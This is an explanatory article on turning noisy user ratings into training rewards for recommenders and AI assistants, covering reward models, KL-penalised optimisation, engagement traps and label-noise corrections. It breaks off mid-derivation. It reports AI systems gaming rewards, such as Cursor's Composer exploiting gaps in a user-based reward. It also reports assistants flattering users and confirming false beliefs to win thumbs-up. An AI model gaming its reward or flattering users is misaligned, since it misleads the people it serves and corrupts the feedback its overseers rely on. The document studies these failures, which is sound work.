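# Learning reward from noisy user feedback in recommendation and assistant systems

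## How a user's rating becomes a training reward

Recommender systems choose videos, songs, products or posts for their users, and AI assistants answer questions. The companies that run these systems record how users react. Some reactions are deliberate ratings, such as a thumbs-up or a survey answer. Others are by-products of use, such as a click, a film abandoned after ten minutes or an irritated follow-up message. Engineers convert part of this record into a number, called the reward, and train the system to produce outputs with higher rewards.

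Engineers optimise the reward as a measurable proxy for what matters, which is roughly whether people are better off for having used the product. The reward is also noisy, because people tap the wrong button, most never rate anything, and a long viewing session can come from boredom as easily as from pleasure. How much harm this noise does depends on how engineers turn the feedback into a reward and train the system on it.

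### The loop

Take an assistant whose users can leave a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down under each answer.

1. A user types a question, and the current version of the assistant answers it.
2. Software logs the question, the answer and whatever the user does next. Most entries contain no rating at all.
3. Engineers fit a reward model, a second model that takes in a question and an answer and predicts the rating.
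4. They optimise the assistant against the reward model. The assistant produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.
5. They run an A/B test: some users, picked at random, get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the engineers compare the two groups.
6. If the new version does better, it replaces the old one. Users react to its answers, and their reactions are the data for the next round.

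A recommender goes through the same cycle, with a ranked list instead of an answer. The pace of the cycle varies. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor, which makes a code editor, can release an improved version of its coding assistant, Composer, every five hours. Its engineers run a suite of tests before each release to catch versions that have become worse. Other developers have tended to go months between releases.

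### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

A policy is a rule that picks an output in each situation, usually by assigning probabilities to the possible outputs and sampling one. The assistant in the example and a recommender are both policies. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for improving a policy by trial and error. The policy acts, each action receives a reward, and training makes the actions with high rewards more probable.

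Another Cursor product, Tab, suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts with a keystroke or ignores. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes a reward that, in simplified form, is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is 40%, showing the suggestion earns 0.4 × 0.75 − 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 on average, so the policy should show it. At 10%, the average is −0.15, so it should show nothing. The three reward values set the break-even point at 25%, so nobody has to program that threshold into the system. With a more elaborate reward of this kind, Cursor trained a model that made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. These figures show that the method produces the behavior it rewards, but they don't measure whether the accepted code was any better.

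The training step uses a result called the policy gradient theorem. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and R for the reward. The direction in which to change the policy's parameters so as to raise average reward is then

gradient of average reward = average of [ R × gradient of log π(a|s) ].

Engineers can estimate the right-hand side from logs, which record what the policy did and how users responded. But the average must be taken over actions drawn from the current policy, and after one update the existing logs come from the previous one. Cursor therefore sends each new version of Tab to users and collects fresh data, a process that took 1.5 to 2 hours when Jackson and colleagues described it.

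Training a recommender on fresh data, meaning users' reactions to its own choices, can matter a good deal. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (OneRec Team, 2025) describes a test at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. When the team trained its recommender only on reactions to videos that an older system had chosen, comments on the main app fell by 5.0% and watch time rose by 1.1% against the previous version. When it added reactions to the new recommender's own choices, keeping the amount of data about the same, comments rose by 6.4%, but the gain in watch time shrank to 0.6%.

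### One choice or a whole sequence

Engineers can treat each output as a separate decision. This set-up is called a contextual bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". The system observes a context (say, that a customer likes dramas), picks one action (showing a newly released film) and receives a reward. It learns nothing about the films it did not show. This is the main difference from ordinary supervised learning, where the correct answer is available for every example. The system must therefore balance showing what has worked before against trying something else to learn about it.

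A bandit has no notion of tomorrow. Sequential reinforcement learning does, because it counts the rewards of later steps as well, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value; with γ = 0.4, it counts for about 0.01%.

The two set-ups can produce different recommendations from the same logs. In *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term*, Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) found that the podcasts a Spotify listener is most likely to try are often not the ones the listener keeps returning to. A bandit rewarded for the first play will favour the podcasts listeners are most likely to try, so the researchers added a prediction of the listening habit that a recommendation might start. In one A/B test, listening time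 attributable to recommendations rose by 81% over 60 days among the affected users. The researchers describe the short-sighted approach as near-universal in the industry, mainly because the effect of one recommendation on months of behaviour is hard to measure.

Assistant training is usually treated as a bandit problem. As Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard method treats one prompt and one response as a complete episode, and the response does not determine the next prompt. An answer that pleases the user now therefore gets its full reward even if it derails the conversation three messages later.

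### What companies record

Explicit feedback is a rating that a user gives deliberately, whereas implicit feedback is behaviour with some other purpose from which engineers infer a rating.

| User signal | Recommenders | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Likes, thumbs, "dislike" buttons, survey answers | Thumbs, emoji reactions, choosing the better of two answers |
| Implicit, immediate | Clicks, plays, watch time, abandoning an item, adding it to a list, following, commenting, forwarding | Asking for the answer again, the tone of the next message, keeping or deleting suggested code |
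| Implicit, delayed | Returning to the app, keeping a subscription | Coming back the next day |

Papers use the term "implicit feedback" differently. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) classes the heart reactions that people leave on Meta's chatbot as implicit, though someone who presses and holds a message and picks a heart is plainly rating it.

Companies rarely use these signals raw. Netflix's *GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) counts long plays and strong explicit feedback as positive examples, with thresholds that differ by type of content, and leaves very short plays and noisy clicks out of the viewing history fed to the model. Watch time must also be corrected for video length, since a long video collects more minutes than a short one whatever its quality. Kuaishou compares each viewing with the same user's past viewings of videos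 of similar length. Roughly the top quarter of viewings get a value of +1, anything the user marks with "dislike" gets −1, and the rest get 0 and drop out of training.

### From ratings to a reward model

Kuaishou's rule and Cursor's three values turn a user's actions directly into a reward, so they work only for outputs that users have seen. During training, an assistant writes vast numbers of answers that no user will read, and a reward model supplies ratings for them. Engineers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's final layer, which predicts the next word, with one that produces a single score. They then train the model to reduce a loss, which is a measure of its error. The choice of loss depends on the form of the feedback.

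For yes/no ratings the usual choice is cross-entropy. Let y be 1 for a thumbs-up and 0 for a thumbs-down, and let p be the predicted probability of a thumbs-up. Then

loss = −[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ].

If the model predicts p = 0.8, the loss is −ln 0.8 = 0.22 when the user gives a thumbs-up and −ln 0.2 = 1.61, about seven times as large, when the user gives a thumbs-down. If users approve of eight in ten answers of this kind, predicting 0.8 every time gives an average loss of 0.50, while predicting 0.95 gives 0.64. The average loss is lowest when the prediction equals the actual frequency of approval, which is why p can be used as a probability. Han and colleagues trained their model of heart reactions with this loss.

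For comparisons, where someone has seen two answers to one prompt and chosen between them, the standard is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's share of their combined strength. Lambert shows the step that turns this into a training loss. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, divide top and bottom by A's strength, and the result is

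P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's choice. If r(A) = 1.5 and r(B) = 0.5, the model assigns A a probability of sigmoid(1) = 0.73. The loss is then 0.31 if the person chooses A and 1.31 if they choose B. Scores of 11.5 and 10.5 would give the same figures, because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores.

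A comparison depends only on the difference between two scores, so anything that raises or lowers both equally cancels out, such as a generous rater or an agreeable topic. The same factors do affect a thumbs-up. However, using only the difference leaves a Bradley-Terry score without a natural zero, so the winner of a comparison may be the less wrong of two wrong answers.

Users rarely supply preference pairs because they came for one answer. Reading two takes twice as long, and the second is often no different in substance. Lambert reproduces a pair from ChatGPT and notes how similar the answers were. Image generators such as Midjourney are an exception, since they show several pictures at once and users can choose at a glance. Engineers can't easily assemble pairs from logs either, because they would need a liked and a disliked answer to the same prompt. Two users seldom type the same prompt,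 and when they do, they seldom rate by the same standard. Companies that want pairs therefore have to interrupt some conversations and ask. Otherwise, they can train on single thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, using cross-entropy or a method designed for them, such as Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO).

### Optimising against the score

With a reward model in place, the obvious next step is to train the policy for the highest possible score. Developers of assistants hold back from this, because the reward model is a rough guide that gets worse as answers become less like those it was trained on, and past some point a rising score goes with worse answers. They subtract a penalty. For prompts x and responses y, the objective is to maximise

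average of r(x, y) − β × KL(policy ‖ reference model).

The reference model is normally the assistant as it was before this stage of training. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have drifted from the reference model's. It is the average of ln(policy probability / reference probability) over responses drawn from the policy. A larger β penalizes this drift more heavily.

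The best policy under this objective has an exact formula. It multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by e^(r/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. If the reference model gives an effusive answer 1% of the time, and the reward model scores effusive answers at 1 and all others at 0, then effusive answers rise to about 2.7% of the total with β = 1 and about 36% with β = 0.25. The reward model and the users are the same in both cases, and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model is lower in the second.

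Best-of-n is a simpler way of applying the same pressure. It draws n responses to a prompt, scores them with the reward model, and keeps the one with the highest score. A company can do this while serving users, without any training, or it can train the policy on the selected responses, as Llama 2 and several other well-known systems did according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In the effusive example, four draws include at least one effusive answer about 4% of the time, and a hundred draws include one about 63% of the time. Raising n therefore has much the same effect as lowering β. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that increasing n can make results worse.

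Recommender systems are often trained with methods that need fewer resources than full reinforcement learning. Netflix trains GenRec, a ranking system built on a language model, to predict what members will watch and enjoy. Separate reward models give more weight in training to the kinds of past viewing more strongly associated with later outcomes, such as members coming back or exploring more of the catalogue. Li and colleagues saw further gains from full reinforcement learning in early experiments but postponed it because of the resources it requires.

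### What an A/B test settles

Users are assigned to versions at random, so a difference between the groups that is too large to be chance must come from the versions. These differences are often tiny. Netflix gave GenRec about 10% of its traffic for four weeks, and its core metric improved by 0.006%, a change that only a very large company could distinguish from noise.

Some A/B tests measure the same reward the system was trained to increase, which limits what they can show. *AIGQ* (2026) found that daily reinforcement learning raised the click rate on suggested searches in a ten-day test at the Chinese shopping site Taobao. Because the training reward was based on clicks, the result confirms that the optimisation works but gives no independent evidence that shoppers were better served.

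Kuaishou's experiments show that the definition of the reward strongly affects the results. The OneRec Team trained one version against a reward model that blended several objectives and another directly on its watch-time rule, then compared both with the company's previous recommender. On the main app, the version trained with the reward model raised comments by 15.5% and follows by 7.3%, while the watch-time version raised them by 0.9% and 2.0%. The watch-time version increased time spent in the app slightly more (0.30% against 0.27%). The team favours direct signals partly because a policy can exploit the errors of a reward model. Direct signals only partly avoid this problem, because watch time is also a proxy, and Cursor's engineers caught Composer exploiting gaps in a reward they had built from real users' behaviour.

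### Users and annotators

Much of the feedback used to train today's assistants came from annotators, people whom a developer pays to judge outputs under written guidelines. Annotators can be asked to compare two answers, check facts and work through dangerous requests that few users would ever send. They are also slow and expensive. Lambert describes a small contract as costing around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. User feedback costs almost nothing and is plentiful, and users know what they wanted from the answer, which an annotator has to guess. But users follow no guidelines, rate only when they feel like it and sometimes rate in bad faith. Interconnects' *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream*, written in 2022, describes a trade-off between quality and quantity, with paid feedback ahead on quality. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' judgements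 may not match ordinary users' priorities. They combined a reward model trained on users' heart reactions with two others, for helpfulness and safety, trained on annotators' comparisons.

### From click logs to assistants

Recommenders came first, appearing with the web in the 1990s. Early ones matched items by description or by the behaviour of people with similar histories. Researchers proposed treating recommendation as reinforcement learning as early as 2005. According to Stanford's *CS234 Assignment 5*, large companies adopted the simpler bandit version before full reinforcement learning, with systems at Microsoft, Netflix and Spotify following Yahoo's work of 2010. In 2022 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, published the design of Monolith, a recommender that keeps training on live user data after release.

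At first, paid annotators provided most of the human feedback used to train language models. OpenAI set the pattern for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) with InstructGPT in 2022. It trained a model on example answers, fitted a reward model to comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts, then optimised the first model against the reward model. Meta had its chatbot BlenderBot 3 learn from the public in the same year, but annotators remained the main source until assistants had enough users to make reactions such as thumbs and hearts worth collecting. It is not public how much of that feedback is now used to train the leading assistants.

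## The difference between approval, satisfaction and benefit

A thumbs-up records how a user felt about an answer a few seconds after reading it. Companies train systems on these reactions, hoping that users who react well are also well served. That hope is justified only to the extent that approval, satisfaction and benefit are correlated.

Approval is the reaction a user gives at once, such as a thumbs-up or a heart. Satisfaction is the user's considered judgement of the experience, which a company might collect by asking the next day whether an evening on the app was worth the time. Benefit is how far the user is in fact better off, and it involves a comparison:

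benefit = how things go for the user with this output − how they would have gone with the alternative.

Benefit is how much better off a user is than they would have been with the alternative, which may be a different answer, a different video or nothing at all. Users can report their approval and satisfaction, which are opinions. Nobody can observe benefit directly, because each user experiences only one of the two outcomes, and users can be wrong about whether they benefited. Engagement, the industry's word for clicks, watch time and session length, is implicit feedback and doesn't directly measure approval, satisfaction or benefit.

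Approval, satisfaction and benefit usually go together. A programmer who gets a fix that works will approve of it, still be satisfied with it the next day, and be better off. Problems arise when the three differ, as in the following cases.

| Case | Approval | Satisfaction | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant correctly refuses to help a user exceed the safe dose of a sleeping pill | Thumbs-down | Often still low, because the user never sees the harm that did not happen | Positive |
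| An assistant points out that the rent in a user's café plan would swallow the profit | Low | Higher once the sting has passed | Positive, if the criticism is right and the user acts on it |
| A recommender plays a sixth video at one in the morning | No rating, but the user keeps watching | Low the next morning | Negative, if the user needed the sleep |
| An assistant advises a user to give a difficult colleague an ultimatum | High | High this week, low next month if the user blames the advice | Negative, if the ultimatum backfires |

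Asking the user again later helps with the video and usually with the café. It helps with the ultimatum only if the company asks late enough and the user connects the failure with the advice. It may never help with the refusal. Some refusals also protect someone else, such as refusing to help a user get into a former partner's email. That refusal is right even if the user gains nothing from it, so a developer needs a separate rule for such cases, whatever measure of user benefit it adopts.

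A low rating is also ambiguous. The café owner may have given the criticism a thumbs-down out of hurt pride, or because the assistant misread the figures, in which case the rating is correct.

### Choosing what one does not want

The late-night video conflicts with the assumption behind most recommenders that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) work out what happens when this assumption fails. They compare a platform to the host of a party where a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. A host who goes by the guest's behaviour refills the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away.

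Their model divides the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts to the item on the screen, and if the item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without deciding anything. Only when an item fails to appeal does the reflective self get to choose between staying and leaving. Four quantities describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
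- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in that time.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. The researchers call this the content's "moreishness".

A session then has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user consumes 1/(1−q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to stop but can't until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1−p) items on average, each at a cost of W. Adding up the phases gives

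session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

welfare = (v − W)/(1−q) − W × p/(1−p).

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and doesn't open it if it expects welfare to be negative.

Suppose v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each. The platform then tests content that is equally valuable but harder to stop consuming.

| Moreishness p | Average session length | Welfare |
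|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 items | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 items | 4 |
| 0.75 | 13 items | 2 |
| 0.8 | 14 items | 1 |
| 0.83 (5/6) | 15 items | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

As a platform increases moreishness, each step looks like an improvement in an A/B test of session length until the last, when the user leaves for good. The earlier data don't predict this. Kleinberg et al. prove that, in general, when only moreishness varies, sessions are longest at the setting where the user's net gain is exactly zero.

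The platform could also have reached 15 items by finding content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer (q = 14/15), and welfare would then have been 7.5. A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the two cases.

Moreish content isn't always bad, however. Suppose that content gets better as it gets more moreish, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Welfare then rises from 5 to 6 at p = 0.5, and falls to zero at about p = 0.9, where sessions are longest at nearly 19 items. A platform that banned all moreish content would leave its users worse off than one that stopped at p = 0.5.

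The researchers assume that the platform wants its users to be happy. The harm comes from misreading behaviour, so changing the business model would not be enough to prevent it. They also assume that the reflective self correctly predicts how much a user will lose by visiting. This is optimistic, because users who underestimate the loss will keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off, and the platform will not lose them as customers. Finally, the researchers treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, a value judgement that critics of paternalism can fairly ask them to defend.

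### Value as a hidden quantity

If no single behaviour can be trusted, a company might combine several. Recommenders commonly use a weighted sum, giving each kind of behaviour, such as a like or a click, its own weight. These weights are hard to choose because people may reply to a post out of anger or click on it just to find out what it is about. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed a more principled method and tried it at Twitter. They borrowed it from the social sciences, where researchers routinely measure things they can't observe directly, such as quality of life.

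The method treats value as a hidden variable V, equal to 1 if the user values a tweet and 0 if not. A tweet's score is the probability that V = 1 given everything the user did with it. Behaviour alone can't determine that probability, because no tweet in the logs is labelled "valued". The designers therefore need an anchor, one signal whose link to value they are willing to assume. At Twitter they chose the "See less often" button and assumed that users do not value the tweets on which they click it.

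A simplified example with invented figures shows how clicks on one button can help calibrate other signals. Assume that users value half of all tweets and click "See less often" on 1% of tweets. Assume also that they never click it on tweets they value and are equally likely to click it on any tweet they don't. The click rate on unvalued tweets is then 2%. If users click the button on 0.2% of the tweets they retweet, a tenth of those tweets are unvalued (0.2/2), so a retweet implies a 90% chance that the user values the tweet. If the click rate is 0.8% on tweets they only open, opening a tweet implies a 60% chance.

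The full model also represents links between behaviours, such as having to open a tweet before replying to it. When fitted to data from millions of users, it ranked a retweet as stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply as stronger than a click. Unlike a weighted sum, it can learn what a combination of behaviours means.

The approach requires designers to state what they mean by value, and the result depends heavily on the behaviour they choose as the anchor. People click "See less often" on things they recognise as unwelcome. They are unlikely to click it on a pleasant falsehood, so this anchor measures something nearer to approval or satisfaction than to benefit. The researchers also had to estimate part of the model by comparing randomly chosen recommendations with those of the existing algorithm, assuming that the two sets differed only in how much users valued them. They warn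 that an algorithm trained for clicks will also raise clicks for reasons other than value. They assessed the result qualitatively rather than by engagement, so it is not known whether users would have been happier with it.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

A later study of the same platform, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), measured the gap between engagement and stated wishes. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had picked for each person. They also fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed, which the user would have seen without the ranking. Participants went through both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether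 they wanted to see tweets like it.

Twitter's own A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform when its ranking algorithm is on. But users rated the tweets the algorithm chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those they would have seen without it, and they rated its choices of political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower.

The tweets the ranking selected also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations, and 0.75 among political tweets) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). After reading them, participants felt worse about those opponents (0.17).

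An obvious remedy is to rank by what users say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by re-sorting each person's twenty or so tweets according to their survey answers. The resulting selection was less angry and less partisan, but almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents remained about as common as before. What people say they want can therefore favour a one-sided feed. If users benefit from an accurate picture of their opponents, satisfaction and benefit diverge in this case. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without increasing exposure to the reader's own side.

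The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already chosen for engagement, so a platform choosing from all its tweets might do better. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Neither limitation much weakens the central comparison, because each person rated both sets.

### Thumbs on Claude conversations

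Assistants collect thumbs where Twitter collected clicks, and a thumb is at least a deliberate judgement. A study by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and two other institutions suggests that deliberate judgements have a blind spot of their own. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They had Claude models label each conversation for its potential to distort one of three things:

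- the user's beliefs, as when the assistant confirms a suspicion that the neighbours are spying;
- the user's value judgements, as when someone asks for a verdict on a partner and the assistant pronounces the partner "toxic";
- the user's actions, as when the assistant writes a whole break-up message for the user to send.

Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these distortions had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The share was also above average where the text showed signs that users had actually come to hold false beliefs, but well below average where it showed signs that their value judgements or actions had been distorted.

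Part of this contrast is built into the method, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people mark an assistant down once they notice the harm. The labels for distorted actions and value judgements often rely on the user expressing regret, and people who have just written that they regret something seldom give a thumbs-up. In a separate, unrated sample, users who had sent messages drafted by Claude wrote things like "it wasn't me". Users who have adopted a false belief don't express this kind of regret, because they still think the belief is true. The finding about beliefs is therefore more informative, since these users approved of conversations that left them worse informed.

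The results on potential need more caution. Someone who asks what to do and gets a firm answer has handed over a decision, which counts as potential for distortion even if the advice was excellent. Some of those thumbs-up will have been deserved, and Sharma and colleagues allow that people may like to defer. Users also rated whole conversations, so their ratings can't be traced to particular replies. The data do not show how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. The pattern did hold across topics, so it is unlikely to arise merely because people rate more kindly when they talk about their private lives.

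The worst cases are rare. In the unrated sample of 1.5 million conversations, 0.076% had severe potential to distort beliefs. Moderate or severe potential of some kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%.

Whether the preference for distorting answers seen in the thumbs ratings carries over to a trained assistant depends on the reward model. The researchers tested one of Anthropic's, which they call a preference model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt an assistant to give distorting answers, drew 32 answers to each from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used best-of-n to select those the reward model scored highest. Selecting from larger samples barely changed the share of distorting answers. The reward model did not show the strong preference for such answers that the raw ratings would suggest,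 but it did not reliably protect against them either. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grader was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

### Flattering advice

Experiments can provide the comparison missing from the thumbs data. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how sycophantic assistants are by giving 11 models questions and statements about what people had done or planned to do. The models affirmed the person's actions 49% more often than human respondents did. They also sided with the writer on 51% of posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

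The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the forum and read a reply that either backed them or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third, 800 people were randomly assigned an agreeable or a disapproving version of a chatbot and discussed a real conflict from their lives with it over eight rounds.

In the live chats, people who had talked to the agreeable chatbot:

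- rated its answers 9% higher in quality;
- were 13% more inclined to use it again;
- felt 25% more in the right, about one point on a seven-point scale;
- were 10% less willing to apologise, make amends or change their own behaviour.

The effects on judgement were larger in the imagined disputes, where people felt 43% to 62% more in the right. Telling participants that the reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not make it less persuasive. Many described the agreeable chatbot as "objective" or "fair". Since users can't easily tell agreement from impartial advice, a policy trained on their ratings could learn to flatter them for higher ratings. Cheng and colleagues think this has probably happened already, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that flattered users too much.

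The main weakness of the live-chat experiment is that it had no balanced adviser for comparison. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025, preprint) instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Dislike of being scolded may therefore explain part of the gap in ratings, and the scolding may also explain part of the gap in willingness to apologise. The researchers had considered a neutral version but found that people often took neutral answers as agreement. The agreeable chatbot, at least, was realistic, since it endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial assistants do.

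The live chats don't measure benefit either. The researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been in the right and owed nobody an apology. Willingness to make amends is also only an intention, and nobody checked whether friendships recovered.

Other evidence suggests that whether people prefer flattery depends on the task. Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people AI advice across 30 kinds of decision from economics and the social sciences. The AI was measurably sycophantic, but on average its advice moved people away from their initial leanings, contrary to what most surveyed experts had predicted. Making the AI more sycophantic weakened this effect, and participants did not prefer the more sycophantic versions. One plausible reason for the difference is that advice about a quarrel, unlike advice about an investment,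 involves judging the person asking.

The wording of the question also matters. Lee (2026), in the Korean blog post *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, summarises an experiment by the psychologists Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. They liked the validating version more and were keener to use it again, but felt they had learned more from the one that challenged them. A thumbs button measures liking, so it would favour the validating version, although asking people what they had learned would reverse the ranking.

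### Who decides what is good for the user

The case for leaving the judgement to users is strong. They know what they were trying to do, while annotators can only guess, and annotators' priorities may differ from the public's. A developer that overrules users' ratings to benefit them may impose its own idea of a good life on millions of people. Sharma and colleagues, whose data are among the best evidence against relying on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, share this concern. They hold that people must discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant that substitutes its own risks disempowering them, even when it is meant to help.

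However, users can rate only what they can see. The people whom Claude had helped to a false belief rated it highly, and the user who was refused an overdose cannot see the harm avoided. Collecting more ratings does not fix this, because averaging removes errors that differ from person to person, and here most people err in the same direction.

The charge of paternalism is weaker when the dispute is about facts. Someone who asks whether the neighbours are spying wants to know the answer, so an assistant that declines to confirm a baseless suspicion serves the user's own aim. Annotators, or anyone else who can check the facts, can judge such answers better than the user can, without taking a view on how the user should live.

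It also has less force where users later reject their own choice. The people who regretted sending Claude's messages were complaining by their own standards, and so is the viewer who resents last night's videos. A company that gives more weight to the later verdict is still letting the user decide. This is the best defence of Kleinberg and colleagues' choice to favour the reflective self, but it has limits. People sometimes tell a survey that they want documentaries, when comedies do them more good after a hard day. Because a considered answer can be given for the sake of respectability, the later verdict deserves more weight than the impulse but shouldn't replace it entirely.

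Some users know the facts, have had time to think and still prefer the flattering answer or a sixth video. If nobody else is harmed, training the system to withhold it is paternalistic, because the user has neither made a mistake nor come to regret the choice. The developer should leave that choice to the user.

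## Errors in the ratings people give

Label noise is the difference between the recorded rating and the rating the user would give without error. Some users tap the wrong button on a small screen, some vote down a correct answer because it was bad news, and a few deliberately give false ratings. The harm depends more on which ratings are wrong than on how many are.

### Kinds of label noise

Statisticians classify label noise by what the probability of an error depends on. *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* (Frénay and Kabán, 2014) distinguishes errors that occur at random, errors whose rate depends on the true label, and errors whose rate also depends on the content of the item. In user feedback, people also disagree with each other, so differences between their pooled ratings can look like errors even when no one has made a mistake.

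| Case | Example | Effect on a ranking of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips at one rate | Users hit the wrong thumb once in twenty ratings, whatever the answer | Gaps shrink, but the order survives |
| Flips that depend on the true rating | The app asks users to confirm a thumbs-down but not a thumbs-up, so more accidental thumbs-up get through | Levels shift, but the order survives |
| Flips that depend on the content | Users vote down helpful answers that bring bad news | The order can reverse |
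| Real disagreement | Experts like short answers and beginners like long ones | The winner may be nobody's favourite |

Whether a rating is an error depends on what it is supposed to measure. If a café owner gives a thumbs-down to an assistant's sound criticism, the rating is an error as a measure of the owner's considered judgment, but accurate as a measure of their immediate reaction.

Frénay and Kabán point out that few real datasets show which labels are wrong. Researchers therefore usually test their methods by deliberately flipping correct labels. Such tests favour methods that assume the same kind of error the researchers introduced.

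### What flips do to an approval rate

Suppose that a share p of users would give an answer a thumbs-up if nobody made mistakes, and that every rating flips with the same probability e. The thumbs-up in the log then come from two sources: approvals that survive, (1 − e)p, and disapprovals that flip, e(1 − p). Adding them gives

recorded approval rate = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With a flip rate of e = 0.2, a true rate of 0.6 becomes 0.56, and a true rate of 0.5 stays at 0.5. The better answer still leads, but by 6 percentage points instead of 10. Any flip rate below 0.5 preserves the order of the answers and multiplies every gap by 1 − 2e. At 0.5 the gaps shrink to zero, so the ratings carry no information.

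Smaller gaps take more ratings to detect, roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2e)². A company needs about 385 ratings of each answer without noise, and about 1,080 with it, to have an 80% chance of telling these two answers apart at the usual 5% significance level. A large platform can easily collect the extra ratings.

If the reward is the recorded approval rate, the noise also shrinks every difference in reward during training to 1 − 2e times its true size, where e is the flip rate. Under the KL-penalised objective, this has the same effect as dividing the penalty weight β by 1 − 2e, so a flip rate of 0.2 acts like a penalty 1.67 times as large. The policy stays closer to the reference model than the engineers intended, which they can correct by lowering β.

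Now let the flip rate depend on the true rating. Write a for the probability that a true thumbs-up enters the log as a thumbs-down, and b for the reverse. Then

recorded approval rate = b + (1 − a − b)p.

The recorded rate still rises with p as long as a + b is less than 1, so the order is preserved here too. But the recorded rate can differ from the true rate, which matters when a policy acts on a threshold. Cursor's simplified reward for code suggestions breaks even at an acceptance rate of 25%. Suppose programmers wrongly reject 30% of the suggestions they would accept after a closer look, and never accept one by mistake. The policy then shows a suggestion only if its true rate is at least 0.25/0.7, or about 36%, so programmers miss the useful suggestions with true rates between 25% and 36%.

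Flips that depend on the content are more dangerous because each answer can have its own flip rate, which can reverse the ranking. For example, a helpful but unwelcome answer might have a true approval rate of 0.6, and a flattering answer 0.5. If the only errors are that users vote down the helpful answer in 30% of the cases where they should approve it, its recorded rate is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, which is 8 points below the flattering answer's. The ranking reverses once users make this error in more than one in six of those cases, because 0.6 × 5/6 = 0.5.

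Collecting more ratings does not correct this error. With 100 ratings of each answer, the helpful one ranks higher about one time in eight, by luck. With 1,000 ratings of each, it almost never does, and the company becomes more confident in the wrong ranking.

### Correcting for known flip rates

If engineers know a and b, they can cancel the noise without finding out which ratings are wrong. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, do this by changing the loss. Write L(up) and L(down) for the ordinary losses on a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. The corrected losses, C(up) and C(down), must average out to the loss on the true rating:

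(1 − a) C(up) + a C(down) = L(up)

b C(up) + (1 − b) C(down) = L(down).

Solving the two equations gives

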